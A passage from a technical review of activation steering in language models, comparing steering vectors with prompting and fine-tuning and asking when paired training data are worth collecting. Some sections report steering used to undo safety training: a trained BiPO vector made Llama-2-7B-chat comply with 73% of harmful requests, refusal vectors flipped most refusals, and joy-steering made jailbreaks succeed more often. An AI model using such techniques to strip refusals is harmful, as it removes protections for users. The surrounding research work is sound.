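AUSteer, by Feng and colleagues, ranks the activations of all layers by how often each one is higher for the good answer than for the bad one across a set of matched pairs. This removes the need to search over layers. If an activation is higher in 90 of 100 pairs and the overall strength is 0.5, AUSteer multiplies it by 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 1.45. The developer still needs paired data and has to choose the overall strength and the number of activations.

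Other choices rest on judgement. In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, a strength of 4/5 improved results slightly more than 2/3, but the researchers chose 2/3 because its effect was more stable. Zhu and Khalili tried four strengths for sycophancy and ran every test at layer 24 because the contrast was clearer there. Adila and colleagues criticise this reliance on trial and error and give a theoretical argument for steering after each complete block. Their argument narrows the choice to one position within each block but doesn't determine how strong a mean shift should be.

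### Access to the model

These costs apply only if the developer can read and change the model's activations. The LinEAS code, for instance, works on an open model that the user has downloaded. Customers of a closed model normally receive only its text, so they can't estimate or apply a vector.

A provider could steer the model for customers who cannot access its activations. EasySteer already lets each request specify its own vectors, so the technical obstacles are small, but the provider would have to offer this and decide which changes to allow. Preference data are easier for these customers to use, because they can collect pairs of outputs without seeing any activations and send the pairs to a provider that offers fine-tuning.

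A computer that can run an open model is usually sufficient to tune a mean shift or Linear-AcT for it. LinEAS needs more memory because it also computes gradients through the model. Rodríguez and colleagues tested their image example on a graphics card with 80 gigabytes of memory. Once someone has trained an intervention and merged it into the model, others can download the altered model and run it without hooks, if their software supports any added bias terms.

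## When is paired data worth collecting for an intervention?

Neither the mean shift nor Linear-AcT needs matched texts, but a researcher can still choose to use them. A person or a language model then has to write a counterpart for each text, such as a polite version of every insult. Matching the texts reduces noise and unintended differences in the vector. Some methods train the vector on preference pairs, so they require paired data.

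### The same precision from a fifth of the data

Take a single neuron whose activations have a variance of 1 on both source and target texts. The average of n independent values has a variance of 1/n. The mean shift subtracts one average from another, and the variances of independent quantities add, so

variance of the shift = 1/n + 1/n = 2/n

Now suppose each target text is a rewritten source text. Two messages about the same barking dog tend to raise or lower the neuron together. If ρ is the correlation between the two activations in a pair, their difference has a variance of 1 + 1 − 2ρ, and averaging over n pairs gives

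variance of the shift = 2(1 − ρ)/n

With ρ = 0.8, the variance with matching is 0.4/n. A variance of 0.01 then requires 40 matched pairs, compared with 200 texts per set without matching.

Paired data is worth collecting if a pair costs less than the unmatched texts it replaces. Matching reduces the number of texts needed by a factor of 1/(1 − ρ), which is 5 at a correlation ρ of 0.8 and 1.25 at 0.2. If people charge eight cents to sort a text, two unmatched texts cost 16 cents, so a pair with a correlation of 0.8 has to cost less than 80 cents. A person who writes careful rewrites may well charge more than that, while a language model can produce one for a cent or two.

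The saving comes from the choice of texts. Keeping track of the pairs doesn't add to it, because the mean shift doesn't depend on the order of the texts.

### Differences that more data cannot remove

Larger sets reduce the noise in the mean shift, but not the effect of a systematic difference between the sets. Suppose 80% of the toxic texts and 20% of the harmless ones are about football, and a neuron's activation is 1 higher in texts about football. The mean shift towards harmless text lowers this neuron's activation by 0.6, whether the sets contain 32 texts or 32,000. The steered model may become less toxic and less likely to mention football. Pairing each toxic text with a harmless one on the same topic would remove this difference.

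Real safety data have a similar problem. In *Genesis Steering*, Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026) estimated refusal vectors from a pool of refusals and a separate pool of compliant answers. In such data, refusals often follow harmful requests and compliant answers often follow harmless ones, so the pools differ in both the requests and the replies. Bodin and colleagues read the activations at the last token of the request, where these two differences are hard to separate.

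Mixing datasets can add further differences between the two sets of examples. In the same study, refusal length alone distinguished one model's training data from other collections with an AUROC of 0.813. If a researcher took refusals from one collection and compliant answers from another, then averaged activations over the replies, the resulting vector could partly make answers longer or shorter.

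Ye and colleagues tested how much matching can remove. One of their prompts contains an instruction to answer with a short sentence about dogs, some example answers, and an unfinished answer: "During the week, I feel less stressed with my". The matched prompt contains only the unfinished answer. On Gemma-2-9B, the activations at the last word of the two prompts had a cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means the same direction. Much of the first prompt's activation therefore had to do with the unfinished sentence rather than dogs.

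Subtracting the partner removes this shared part. The table gives the fraction of outputs that showed the target behaviour and stayed readable, averaged over tasks on topics, style, refusal and nonsense answers.

| | Target prompts only | Minus ordinary contrast prompts | Minus matched endings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 28.8% | 60.1% | 86.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.8% | 34.8% | 54.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.6% | 58.4% | 72.5% |

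These results are for averaged activations. When Ye and colleagues used the main direction of variation instead of the average, matching improved Gemma's score less, from 76.9% to 86.2%. The matched endings also contain no instruction, so matching may not explain the whole gain. Still, these pairs take almost no work to make, because a researcher creates the second prompt by deleting part of the first.

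### When the pairs differ by one letter

Panickssery and colleagues' contrastive activation addition (CAA) takes matching almost as far as it can go, because its paired texts differ only in the answer letter after a multiple-choice question. CAA reads the activations h at that letter in one layer and averages the differences:

v = (1/n) Σ [ h(question, letter showing the behaviour) − h(question, other letter) ]

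The two prompts in a pair are identical up to the answer letter, so the question's topic and length can't influence the vector. But the pair isolates the choice of a letter, which may not represent the behaviour well. Cao and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B-chat a question about buried gold and appended the letter for claiming it without telling anyone. They then added CAA's wealth-seeking vector and let the model continue, and it wrote that it could not recommend claiming the wealth. With harmful requests, they saw this kind of mismatch between the letter and the continuation in every training example.

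### Reading activations before the behaviour appears

Ye and colleagues also varied where they read the activations, but applied the vector the same way. They used requests for a behaviour, such as an emoji-heavy style, with or without an answer showing it. The table gives average success across the three models.

| Text given to the model | Last token | Average over all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Request only | 47.6% | 33.3% |
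| Request and answer | 24.8% | 42.6% |
| Answer only | 21.6% | 19.8% |

The best vectors came from activations at the end of the request, before the model had written anything. Some of the worst came from answers full of emoji. Ye and colleagues conclude that steering works best with activations from the point where the model is about to produce the behaviour.

Results on tasks with a single short answer support this explanation. Vectors taken from just before the answer steered far better than vectors taken from text that included it. A model has to work out the opposite of "big" before it writes "small", and little of that computation remains afterwards. In a style task, the model keeps producing the style throughout the answer, which may be why averaging activations over a request and its answer also worked fairly well.

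The scores are the best from a search over layers and strengths, so a developer who fixes the settings in advance should expect weaker results. The ranking of the main conditions held when Ye and colleagues chose the settings on separate questions. Their result suggests that collections of finished texts, such as the toxic comments used for LinEAS, may be a weak source of steering signals, but they tested only added vectors and did not include toxicity. A developer can test whether this holds by running the model on a few dozen requests and reading the activations at the last token of each.

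### Training a vector on preference pairs

CAA only records what the model computes while reading the pairs. BiPO instead trains the vector to change which answer the model is likely to write. Cao and colleagues pair two complete answers to a question x, one that shows the target behaviour (y_t) and one that shows the opposite (y_o). The loss has the form of DPO's:

loss = −log σ( dβ [ log( π(y_t | x, dv) / π(y_t | x) ) − log( π(y_o | x, dv) / π(y_o | x) ) ] )

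Here π(y | x, dv) is the probability of an answer when the vector dv is added, and π(y | x) is its probability without steering. Both come from the same frozen model, and only v changes during training. The sign d is randomly 1 or −1. When d is 1, training makes the target answer more likely relative to the opposite one, and when d is −1, the model is steered with −v and training favours the opposite answer.

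Suppose adding v raises the target answer's log-probability by 3 and lowers the opposite answer's by 5. With β = 0.1, the loss for adding v is 0.371. If subtracting v lowers the target answer's log-probability by only 1 and leaves the other unchanged, the loss for subtracting v is 0.644. Training would therefore keep adjusting the vector until it also worked in reverse.

Cao and colleagues used between 307 and 700 training questions per behaviour. To make the pairs for harmful requests, they first had to fine-tune a copy of Llama to comply, because the original model refused to write the harmful answers.

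BiPO's trained vector made Llama-2-7B-chat comply with 73% of harmful requests, while CAA's vector and a vector averaged from free-form pairs both left compliance at 0%. All three changed the same layer, so training probably accounts for much of the difference. Subtracting BiPO's vector reduced the success rate of a jailbreak attack from 16% to 0%. Subtracting the free-form average reduced it to 3%, and subtracting CAA's vector left it at 16%. Applying BiPO's persona vectors at a strength of 1 barely changed MMLU accuracy.

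### Dropping the reference model

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, argue that BiPO's comparison with the unsteered model holds the vector back. An answer to a programming question that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge is very unlikely without steering, so staying close to the original model works against the goal. Their method, Reference-free Preference Steering (RePS), compares the two answers directly. If y_c contains the concept and y is a plain answer, the gap under steering is

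Δ₊ = (w / |y_c|) · log p(y_c | x, steered) − (1 / |y|) · log p(y | x, steered)

where |y| is the number of tokens in an answer. Dividing by length prevents the loss from favouring short answers. The weight w is how much lower the log-probability of y_c is than that of y without steering, and it is at least 1. The original model thus still affects the loss through w, but no longer serves as a baseline for each answer.

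A second gap, Δ₋, swaps the answers and removes the concept from the activations instead of adding it:

h′ = h − max(h · v, 0) · v / ‖v‖²

If v is (1, 0), this turns the activations (3, 4) into (0, 4) and leaves (−3, 4) unchanged. The full loss is −log σ(Δ₊) − log σ(Δ₋), which trains one vector both to add a concept and to suppress it.

RePS used only 72 pairs per concept. The original benchmark had 72 answers with the concept and 72 without, but the two sets answered different instructions. To make pairs, Wu and colleagues generated a plain answer to each instruction that already had an answer with the concept, which took 72 extra answers per concept.

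On four Gemma models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, RePS was better at adding concepts than both BiPO and ordinary next-token training on the answers with the concept. At suppressing concepts, it matched next-token training on the Gemma-2 models and did better on the larger Gemma-3 models. These results show what a preference loss adds to a trained intervention, but they don't compare RePS with a simple mean difference.

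### Training sparse features

Bounhar, Elbadry and colleagues (2026), in *YaPO*, kept BiPO's loss but changed what the vector acts on. Their method, Yet another Policy Optimization (YaPO), uses a sparse autoencoder. If Enc and Dec are the halves that convert activations into separate features and back, YaPO changes the activations h to

h′ = Dec( max( Enc(h) + dλv, 0 ) ) + [ h − Dec(Enc(h)) ]

The last term adds back whatever the autoencoder loses, so h′ equals h when v is zero. Bounhar and colleagues call the method reference-free, but their loss still divides by the unsteered model's probabilities, as BiPO's does.

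YaPO was trained to distinguish closely related cultures, such as Moroccan and Egyptian customs in Arabic. The dataset has about 1,400 to 1,600 questions per country, each written once with the country named and once without. On Gemma-2-2B, YaPO's vector has about 65,000 numbers, compared with 2,304 for an ordinary steering vector, and training took ten minutes on eight graphics cards. Its training loss fell below 0.1 within 150 steps, while BiPO's was still above 0.3 after 600. YaPO requires an existing autoencoder for the model, and the autoencoder must also run during generation.

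### Does it help to use the model's own training data?

Bodin and colleagues suggest drawing examples from the data that taught the model the behaviour, which they call genesis steering. Their vector is the mean shift between 128 refusals and 128 compliant answers, which are unpaired. They tested it on Tülu-3-8B, whose fine-tuning data are public, and on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was not known to have trained on any of the datasets. They scored each vector by the share of prompts it could flip, from refusal to compliance or the reverse, at one or more of the strengths they tried.

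| Source of the examples | Tülu-3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix (in Tülu's training data) | 99.0% | 96.0% |
| WildJailbreak (in Tülu's training data) | 95.6% | 90.7% |
| CoCoNot (in Tülu's training data) | 92.4% | 86.7% |
| CoCoNot, rows left out of training | 92.8% | 88.7% |
| HH-RLHF | 97.7% | 93.5% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 92.9% | 79.4% |
| Do-Not-Answer | 73.0% | 66.7% |

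The three datasets from Tülu's training averaged 6.6 points more than the other four on Tülu. But their lead was 9.0 points on Llama, so they may simply be better datasets for this purpose. The half of CoCoNot that Tülu had trained on did no better than the half left out, which supports this reading. Much of the gap on Tülu also comes from Do-Not-Answer, the weakest dataset.

When the training data are secret, Bodin and colleagues propose guessing which examples the model was trained on, for instance by the probability it assigns to them. On Tülu, the 128 refusals and 128 compliant answers ranked highest this way scored 97.4% to 97.9%, while random draws of the same size averaged 96.6%. On Llama, this selection lowered the score from 94.3% to between 48.9% and 88.5%. The choice of dataset matters, but these results give little reason to search for the model's own training examples.

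### How many examples are enough?

The random draws also show that a refusal vector needs little unmatched data. Using the whole pool instead of 128 examples of each kind raised the score by only 0.7 points on both models. LinEAS also worked with 32 sentences per set and remained reliable with 1,024.

More contrast pairs can still let a developer steer more strongly. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) varied the number of pairs for several behaviours, including a vegan persona. Vectors from few pairs worked best at low strengths, while vectors from many pairs kept improving at higher strengths. The raw difference between the average activations for the two sides of the pairs shrank as pairs were added, but steering improved.

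The variance formula can explain both findings. Noise in each of d neurons adds to the length of the vector, so with unmatched sets and a variance of 1 per neuron,

expected squared length = true squared length + 2d/n

With 2,304 neurons and 32 texts per set, noise adds 144 to the vector's squared length, as much as a real difference of length 12 would. With 1,024 texts per set, it adds only 4.5. A vector computed from few examples is therefore longer, but more of its length is noise, and a high steering strength multiplies the noise along with the useful part.

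A single example is enough when the goal is only to reproduce one sentence, as with Subramani and colleagues' vectors. Steering a behaviour is harder because the effect has to carry over to new prompts. Cao and colleagues note that Turner and colleagues' vectors, each taken from a single pair of prompts, don't work consistently across behaviours and prompts.

For some behaviours, extra data may not help much. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied 36 multiple-choice datasets on Llama-2-7B-chat and found that steering was more reliable when the activation differences within pairs pointed in similar directions. If they point in many directions, averaging more of them gives a stable vector that still fits few individual prompts. Braun attributes such failures to behaviours that no single direction represents well. Checking whether the differences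 align requires matched pairs, because unmatched sets don't provide a difference for each example.

### Where pairs repay their cost

Bounhar and colleagues' tests on Gemma-2-2B give mixed evidence on whether paired data is worth collecting. The cultural scores in the table combine questions that name the country with questions that don't, so methods that do well on both score higher. General behaviours, such as power-seeking and hallucination, are scored from 1 to 4, with higher scores meaning stronger behaviour.

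| | Culture: multiple choice | Culture: written answers | General behaviours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 26.7% | 1.59 | 1.65 |
| CAA | 37.4% | 0.90 | 1.90 |
| BiPO | 30.7% | 2.05 | 1.68 |
| YaPO | 41.2% | 2.22 | 1.76 |

Training on pairs clearly helped with written answers about culture, where CAA did worse than no steering. CAA may have done badly there partly because the steering was too strong, since its multiple-choice accuracy often collapsed at strengths above 0.5. CAA's simple average had the strongest effect on the general behaviours, and CAA also beat BiPO on multiple-choice questions about culture.

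Training had even less of an advantage on a larger model. On Gemma-2-9B, a method that averages sparse features without training them scored 5.94 on written answers in Arabic, compared with 5.67 for YaPO and 5.60 for BiPO. Bounhar and colleagues tuned the strength of the averaging method but not of the trained ones, so the ranking could change if all three were tuned equally.

CAA also uses matched pairs, so these results concern how to use pairs more than whether to collect them. The best evidence against collecting pairs comes from the refusal vectors, which flipped over 90% of prompts using unmatched pools. Safety training has probably given these models a strong distinction between requests to refuse and requests to answer, which can be found even with imperfect data. Pairs are more valuable when the target is a fine distinction, when the available sets differ in an obvious, unwanted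 way, or when a simple average has failed, as it did for harmful requests in Cao and colleagues' tests.

A developer who is unsure can write 30 pairs first and measure the correlation between the activations of the two texts in each pair. If the correlation averages 0.8 across neurons, it is worth paying up to five times as much for pairs as for unmatched texts. If it is close to zero, the money is better spent on more unmatched examples, unless the two sets also differ in topic or length.

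## How does steering compare with prompting and fine-tuning across many tasks?

Across many tasks, a well-written prompt usually beats a simple steering vector. Fine-tuning often does better than the steering vector but worse than the prompt, though the order changes with the task, the model and the amount of tuning. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) notes that researchers mostly compare steering methods with each other or with prompting, and seldom with fine-tuning.

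### Five hundred concepts

In *AxBench* (2025), Wu, Arora and colleagues compared steering, prompting and fine-tuning on versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B trained to follow instructions. The goal was to make the model include a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in answers to unrelated requests. For each layer they studied, they took 500 concepts from automatically generated labels for sparse autoencoder features.

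The data for each concept consisted of 72 answers containing it, written by a language model, and 72 ordinary answers to other requests. This data cost less than a cent per concept, at under $0.00006 per example. The fine-tuning methods trained the model to predict the 72 answers containing the concept, without using preference data. For prompting, a language model wrote an instruction based on the concept's description.

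A judge model then rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for containing the concept (C), addressing the request (I) and reading fluently (F). The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

Ratings of 1, 2 and 2 give an overall score of 1.5, and a zero on any rating makes the overall score zero. For each steering method and concept, Wu, Arora and colleagues tried 14 strengths on five requests, then tested the best one on five others.

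The table shows scores for interventions at layer 20. The last four rows come from *Beyond Steering Vector* (Jin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), which tested some later methods and collected published scores for others.

| | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| LoReFT | 0.722 | 0.777 |
| Full fine-tuning (20 concepts only) | 0.714 | not tested |
| LoRA adapter | 0.641 | 0.602 |
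| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Mean shift | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.151 | 0.191 |
| Vector trained to predict the answers | 0.001 | 0.024 |
| Linear-AcT | 0.144 | 0.270 |
| RePS | 0.606 | 0.892 |
| HyperSteer | 0.742 | 1.091 |
| FLAS | 1.025 | 1.185 |

The mean shift did very badly, averaging 0.178. An answer with no zero rating scores at least 1, so at most 18% of the answers were minimally acceptable on all three counts. Linear-AcT did no better, which fits the earlier toxicity tests, where the two methods were also about equal. Applying Linear-AcT to all layers gave 0.187 on the smaller model and 0.161 on the larger one.

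Prompting improved greatly on the larger model, while the LoRA adapter did not. The ranking does not cleanly separate fine-tuning from steering, because LoReFT, the best fine-tuning method, is a version of ReFT and therefore a form of activation steering. The same study introduced ReFT-r1, which trains a single direction both to detect a concept and to add it.

### What better training changed

RePS, which trains on preference pairs, scored about three times as high as the mean shift on both models, but still lower than prompting. Some of the gain over the mean shift may come from the form of the intervention, because Wu, Yu and colleagues used RePS to train LoRA and ReFT interventions as well as vectors.

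The near-zero score of the vector trained to predict the answers reflects that training setup more than a limit of vectors in general. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) compares a trained shift of the activations with a LoRA adapter under the same protocol, on 500 AxBench concepts in Gemma-2-2B, and the shift came close to the adapter. The shift scored 0.867 and the adapter 0.914, a difference of 0.047 with an interval of 0.021 to 0.072. These scores are not comparable with those in the table, because this test used shorter answers and different requests.

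Sparse autoencoders also scored higher when researchers chose features more carefully. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) reports nearly three times the original score with features selected by their effect on the output. However, its replication without this selection also scored higher than the original, possibly because the requests differed or the judge was unstable. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) came close to LoRA's score by using labelled data to select and describe features.

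HyperSteer and FLAS (flow-based activation steering) train a second network that reads a concept's description and produces the intervention. FLAS moves the activations in several small steps:

hₖ₊₁ = hₖ + (T/N) · v(hₖ, tₖ, c)

Here c is the description, N is the number of steps, tₖ marks progress through them, and T sets the strength. The network v computes a new direction at each step from the current activations. If v always returned the same vector, this would be ordinary steering with strength T. On concepts absent from training, using three steps instead of one raised the score on Gemma-2-2B from 0.837 to 1.015.

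Jin and colleagues describe FLAS as the first learned steering method to beat prompting consistently on AxBench. On unseen concepts, FLAS scored 1.015 and prompting 0.762 on the smaller model, but the scores on the larger model were 1.113 and 1.091. That 0.022 lead could easily be noise, since the confidence interval for FLAS's score on the smaller model ran from 0.968 to 1.060.

FLAS also requires substantial training. It trains 98 million parameters for Gemma-2-2B, about 120 times as many as the adapter in the LinEAS toxicity test, and 255 million for Gemma-2-9B. On the smaller model, it needed somewhere between 1,900 and 5,500 training concepts to outperform prompting. Once FLAS is trained, adding a concept takes only a written description.

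### Broad traits and exact words

A steering vector may make a model's responses more enthusiastic but fail to insert a particular word. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested broad and specific goals separately with SteerEval, a benchmark of 72 concepts in personality, sentiment and language features. Level 1 sets a broad goal, such as expressing autonomy. Level 2 specifies how to express it, for example through self-directed choice, and level 3 requires exact wording, such as the term "self-authored".

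Each concept has 70 training pairs whose two answers differ as little as possible. Xu, Xu and colleagues tested instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and tuned the steering strength on five validation examples per concept. The judge scored answers on the same three criteria as AxBench, but on a scale from 0 to 4. The table shows the harmonic mean of the three scores, averaged over the models and domains.

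| | Level 1: broad goal | Level 2: manner | Level 3: exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.99 | 1.02 | 0.07 |
| Prompt without examples | 2.85 | 3.06 | 2.98 |
| Prompt with three example pairs | 3.14 | 3.36 | 3.20 |
| Mean shift | 2.79 | 2.80 | 0.13 |
| RePS | 2.89 | 2.75 | 1.31 |

For broad goals, the mean shift nearly matched a plain prompt, and training on preferences added little. The mean shift hardly worked for exact wording, where RePS did much better but scored less than half as much as prompting. Applying the same shift at every token may be a poor way to make a specific word appear once, in a suitable place.

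This helps explain the low scores on AxBench. Wu, Arora and colleagues acknowledge that their concept labels often describe particular tokens rather than broader ideas, so many resemble level 3. AxBench's mean shift also picks up unrelated differences in topic, because its positive and negative examples answer different requests, whereas SteerEval's paired answers share a question.

### Emotions and personality

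*Psychological Steering in LLMs* (Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues, 2025) compared DPO, SFT, prompting and steering vectors as ways to make four instruction-tuned models express emotions such as anger and joy. In open-ended tasks, the models described their feelings, invented memories or completed ambiguous situations, and GPT-4o identified the emotion expressed. The models also chose their current emotion from a list.

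The table shows representative results for Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-4o rated fluency from 1 to 5.

| | Open-ended answers with the target emotion | Correct choice from a list | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt without examples | 74.6% | 100% | 4.9 |
| Prompt with examples, high intensity | 87.3% | 100% | 4.6 |
| Mean shift in two middle layers | 74.6% | 98.6% | 4.3 |
| Classifier direction in all layers, high strength | 92.4% | 33.8% | 2.4 |
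| SFT | 73.5% | 46.7% | 4.8 |
| DPO | 57.8% | 34.0% | 4.5 |

Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that a steering vector scored highest on open-ended answers but ruined the fluency of the text. They treat a fluency score below 4 as a failure of the method, so prompting with examples ranks first. The mean shift matched the plain prompt on open-ended answers, with some loss of fluency. Adjusting its strength also controlled intensity more smoothly than adding words such as "slightly" to a prompt.

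DPO's poor result is weak evidence against preference training. Its training pairs contrasted texts with and without an emotion, so they did not record which answer people preferred. DPO also used a different dataset from SFT and trained for only 128 steps, compared with 2,048 for SFT. But Banayeeanzade and colleagues report that longer DPO runs led to unstable training and erratic effects, so the small number of steps doesn't fully explain the poor result.

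For personality, the ranking of methods depended on the test. SFT and DPO changed the answers to a multiple-choice questionnaire on extraversion, but had less effect on responses to everyday situations and on writing style. A steering vector applied to a few middle layers matched or beat the best prompt on both harder tests. Prompting with examples pushed nearly all the situational responses to the maximum rating, leaving little variety.

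The researchers also checked side effects with TrustLLM, a collection of tests of truthfulness, safety, fairness and privacy. Models steered towards an emotion were less likely to correct a false claim in a question. Joy increased bias and made jailbreaks more successful. Anger made the language more toxic but the model less likely to leak private information, perhaps because it gave shorter answers and refused more often. Prompting for joy also weakened resistance to jailbreaks, so part of this damage comes from the emotion and would occur with any method that induces it.

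Two newer studies report better results for steering on narrower tasks. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) trains interventions to imitate a prompt's effect on the model's activations. The best version, which varies the steering strength from one activation to the next, beat prompting on persona traits in all three models, while a version with constant strength did so in two. The method did not consistently win in other settings.

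*Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) compares steering with SFT on judging arguments by their logic instead of how believable they sound. On an accuracy measure that penalises bias from believable content, Qwen-2.5-7B scored 95.0 in English with steering and 98.6 with SFT. Steering scored slightly higher than SFT in widely used languages (85.4 versus 84.6) but lower in less common ones (65.3 versus 70.1).

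### The same vector on different prompts

A steering vector can work on average and still fail often. If it makes a behaviour 20 percentage points more likely on 70 prompts and 20 points less likely on another 30, the average gain is still 8 points. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), Tan, Chanin and colleagues found that a vector's effect varied greatly from input to input and on some inputs was the reverse of the intended one. Vectors often still worked in new settings, but for several concepts reasonable changes to the prompt made them fail.

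Braun's later study suggests one reason, since it linked unreliable steering to activation differences that point in many directions. There was a related weakness in the emotion tests, where the same vector produced the target emotion in 92.4% of open-ended answers but only 33.8% of choices from a list. Fine-tuning has this problem too, with SFT scoring 73.5% and 46.7%.

Steering a different model usually means repeating the method on that model, because a vector of 2,304 numbers from Gemma-2-2B doesn't fit a model with 4,096 activations per layer. The method may transfer well. Banayeeanzade and colleagues found the same general pattern in all four of their models, and Jin and colleagues reached 0.960 on unseen concepts after retraining FLAS for Qwen3-4B.

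Steering fewer activations is one possible remedy. Feng and colleagues tested this with Llama-2-7B-chat on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. The unsteered model answered 70.5% correctly. Steering a whole attention head with an existing method called SADI raised accuracy to 73.7%, while steering only one of the head's 128 activations raised it to 74.5%. Some other activations lowered accuracy when steered alone. Steering four helpful activations together worked better than steering one, but adding two harmful ones removed some of the gain.

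The single activation was the best of 32 that Feng and colleagues tried in this head, so part of its small lead may be luck. The result still shows that a vector can combine useful changes with harmful ones. The balance between them could differ from prompt to prompt, which would make the whole vector unreliable.

Another difficulty is that doubling the strength need not double the effect. *DIAL* (2026) attributes this to training examples that either follow an instruction or don't, with nothing in between. It creates intermediate targets by combining the model's next-token probabilities with and without the instruction:

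p_target ∝ p_without^(1−α) · p_with^α

Suppose the model must choose between two words, and an instruction raises the first word's probability from 10% to 40%. The target probability for that word is 21% at steering strength α = 0.5, 40% at α = 1 and 80% at α = 2. A small network learns to change the activations so that the model matches these targets without the instruction in its prompt. The paper reports that concept scores rise steadily with α, and that the steered Gemma-2-9B runs at 96% to 99% of its normal speed.

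### Why the results disagree

Prompting was a strong baseline in AxBench but a weak one in the LinEAS toxicity test, which used one short instruction throughout. A base model has only learned to continue text, so it is unlikely to follow such an instruction. AxBench used instruction-tuned models and wrote a separate instruction for each concept. Prompting scores also jumped from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B, which suggests that steering will compare better with prompting in studies of small models.

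AxBench's tuning favoured steering, because it chose the best of 14 steering strengths for each concept but tested only one instruction per concept. Steering still ranked lower than prompting. A developer who used one default strength for every concept should expect lower scores than those in the table, except with FLAS, for which Jin and colleagues used the same strength throughout.

Studies also differ in how they penalise incoherent text. A toxicity classifier alone can rank a model first even when its text is incoherent, and would have done so with contrastive activation addition in the LinEAS test. AxBench gives zero to any answer that is not fluent. *UniSteer* (2026) averages trait scores only over outputs above a coherence threshold, so a method is not penalised even if half its outputs are incoherent.

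Stricter quality requirements can also distort a comparison. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) rescored 50 AxBench concepts, counting only those with high enough ratings for fluency and addressing the request. Raising the required rating from 1.2 to 1.5 out of 2 cut the gain of the paper's own method by 119 percentage points, while methods that barely changed the text lost almost nothing. Linear-AcT's measured gain rose from 128% to 138%, but only because the stricter rule removed concepts that Linear-AcT handled badly. No concepts remained when the required rating was above 1.7.

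### Which comparisons used equal data

Giving every method the same examples is harder than it sounds, because the methods need different kinds of data.

| Comparison | Data for each method | Preference-based training |
|---|---|---|
| AxBench | The same 144 examples per concept, of which fine-tuning used 72; the prompt used only a description | None in the original test |
| SteerEval | The same 70 pairs for all vectors; prompts used none or three | RePS |
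| Emotions and personality | Different datasets and training lengths | DPO |
| LinEAS toxicity test | The same 32 sentences per set; reinforcement learning also used a classifier | None |

*Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) compares steering with fine-tuning on 11 tasks under nearly equal conditions. Its steering methods train on the same examples as LoRA and ReFT, and all of them intervene at every token and use the smallest possible adapters. But the steering methods also use a second dataset to find their vectors, and each task has only 50 test prompts.

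Comparisons that give each method equal computation are even rarer. In the LinEAS test, the slowest method took more than a thousand times as long to train as the fastest. A FLAS network learns from thousands of concepts, while a mean shift uses only one. A lower score for the mean shift therefore often reflects much less computation and training data.

Only the study of emotions and personality compares steering with weights trained by DPO, and it used different data for the two methods. SteerEval's 70 pairs per concept could be used to train either a DPO adapter or a RePS vector, but Xu, Xu and colleagues did not test any fine-tuned weights.

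## What does steering offer for safety, and what are its side effects?

Steering lets a developer respond to a fault in a model without retraining it. In experiments, it has made models less toxic, somewhat more truthful and harder to draw into harmful role-play. It can also change how often a model refuses requests, even when the steering vector was meant for something else, and tests of general knowledge usually don't detect this change.

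### A fix on the same day

Suppose a chatbot insults people who ask about their debts. Its developer could collect preference pairs and fine-tune the model again, or could gather a few dozen insulting and polite replies, estimate a steering intervention from them, and apply it the same day. The developer could then adjust the intervention's strength, or remove it if it caused trouble. Steering this way would not require paying people to write or rank harmful text.

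Estimating the intervention takes only minutes, but finding good settings takes longer, and developers must also check a safety fix for side effects. The intervention is simple to remove unless the developer has merged it into the weights and kept no copy of the original model.

Steering saves human labour mainly when suitable examples already exist, as they did for toxicity, or when a model can generate them. Testing the steered model still requires harmful prompts and a reliable judge of its answers.

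### More truthful answers, from a low start

Rodríguez and colleagues tested Linear-AcT on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They used its multiple-choice form, in which a model scores a point if it gives the one correct answer a higher probability than every false one.

| | Gemma-2-2B: TruthfulQA | Gemma-2-2B: MMLU | Llama-3-8B: TruthfulQA | Llama-3-8B: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
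| No steering | 21.1% | 53.1% | 25.5% | 65.4% |
| Turner and colleagues' vector | 23.0% | 52.8% | 26.2% | 65.4% |
| AurA | 21.2% | 52.7% | 25.3% | 65.4% |
| ITI with classifier | 24.5% | 51.4% | 30.1% | 64.7% |
| Mean shift | 25.1% | 51.8% | 32.9% | 64.8% |
| Linear-AcT | 26.0% | 51.5% | 33.2% | 64.8% |

Linear-AcT raised the score by about 5 points on Gemma and 8 on Llama, and lowered MMLU accuracy by 1.6 and 0.6 points. The mean shift produced most of the same gain. AurA, which can only dampen activations, had almost no effect. Even with Linear-AcT, Gemma still got 74% of the questions wrong and Llama 67%, so neither became a reliable source of facts.

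Steering against misconceptions also doesn't guarantee that a model will stop making things up. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) applied five steering methods to three instruction-tuned models and checked the models' answers to questions based on Wikipedia. On Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-7B, no method made much difference. On Llama-3.1-8B, two methods improved accuracy by roughly 50% over the unsteered model.

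### Persona vectors

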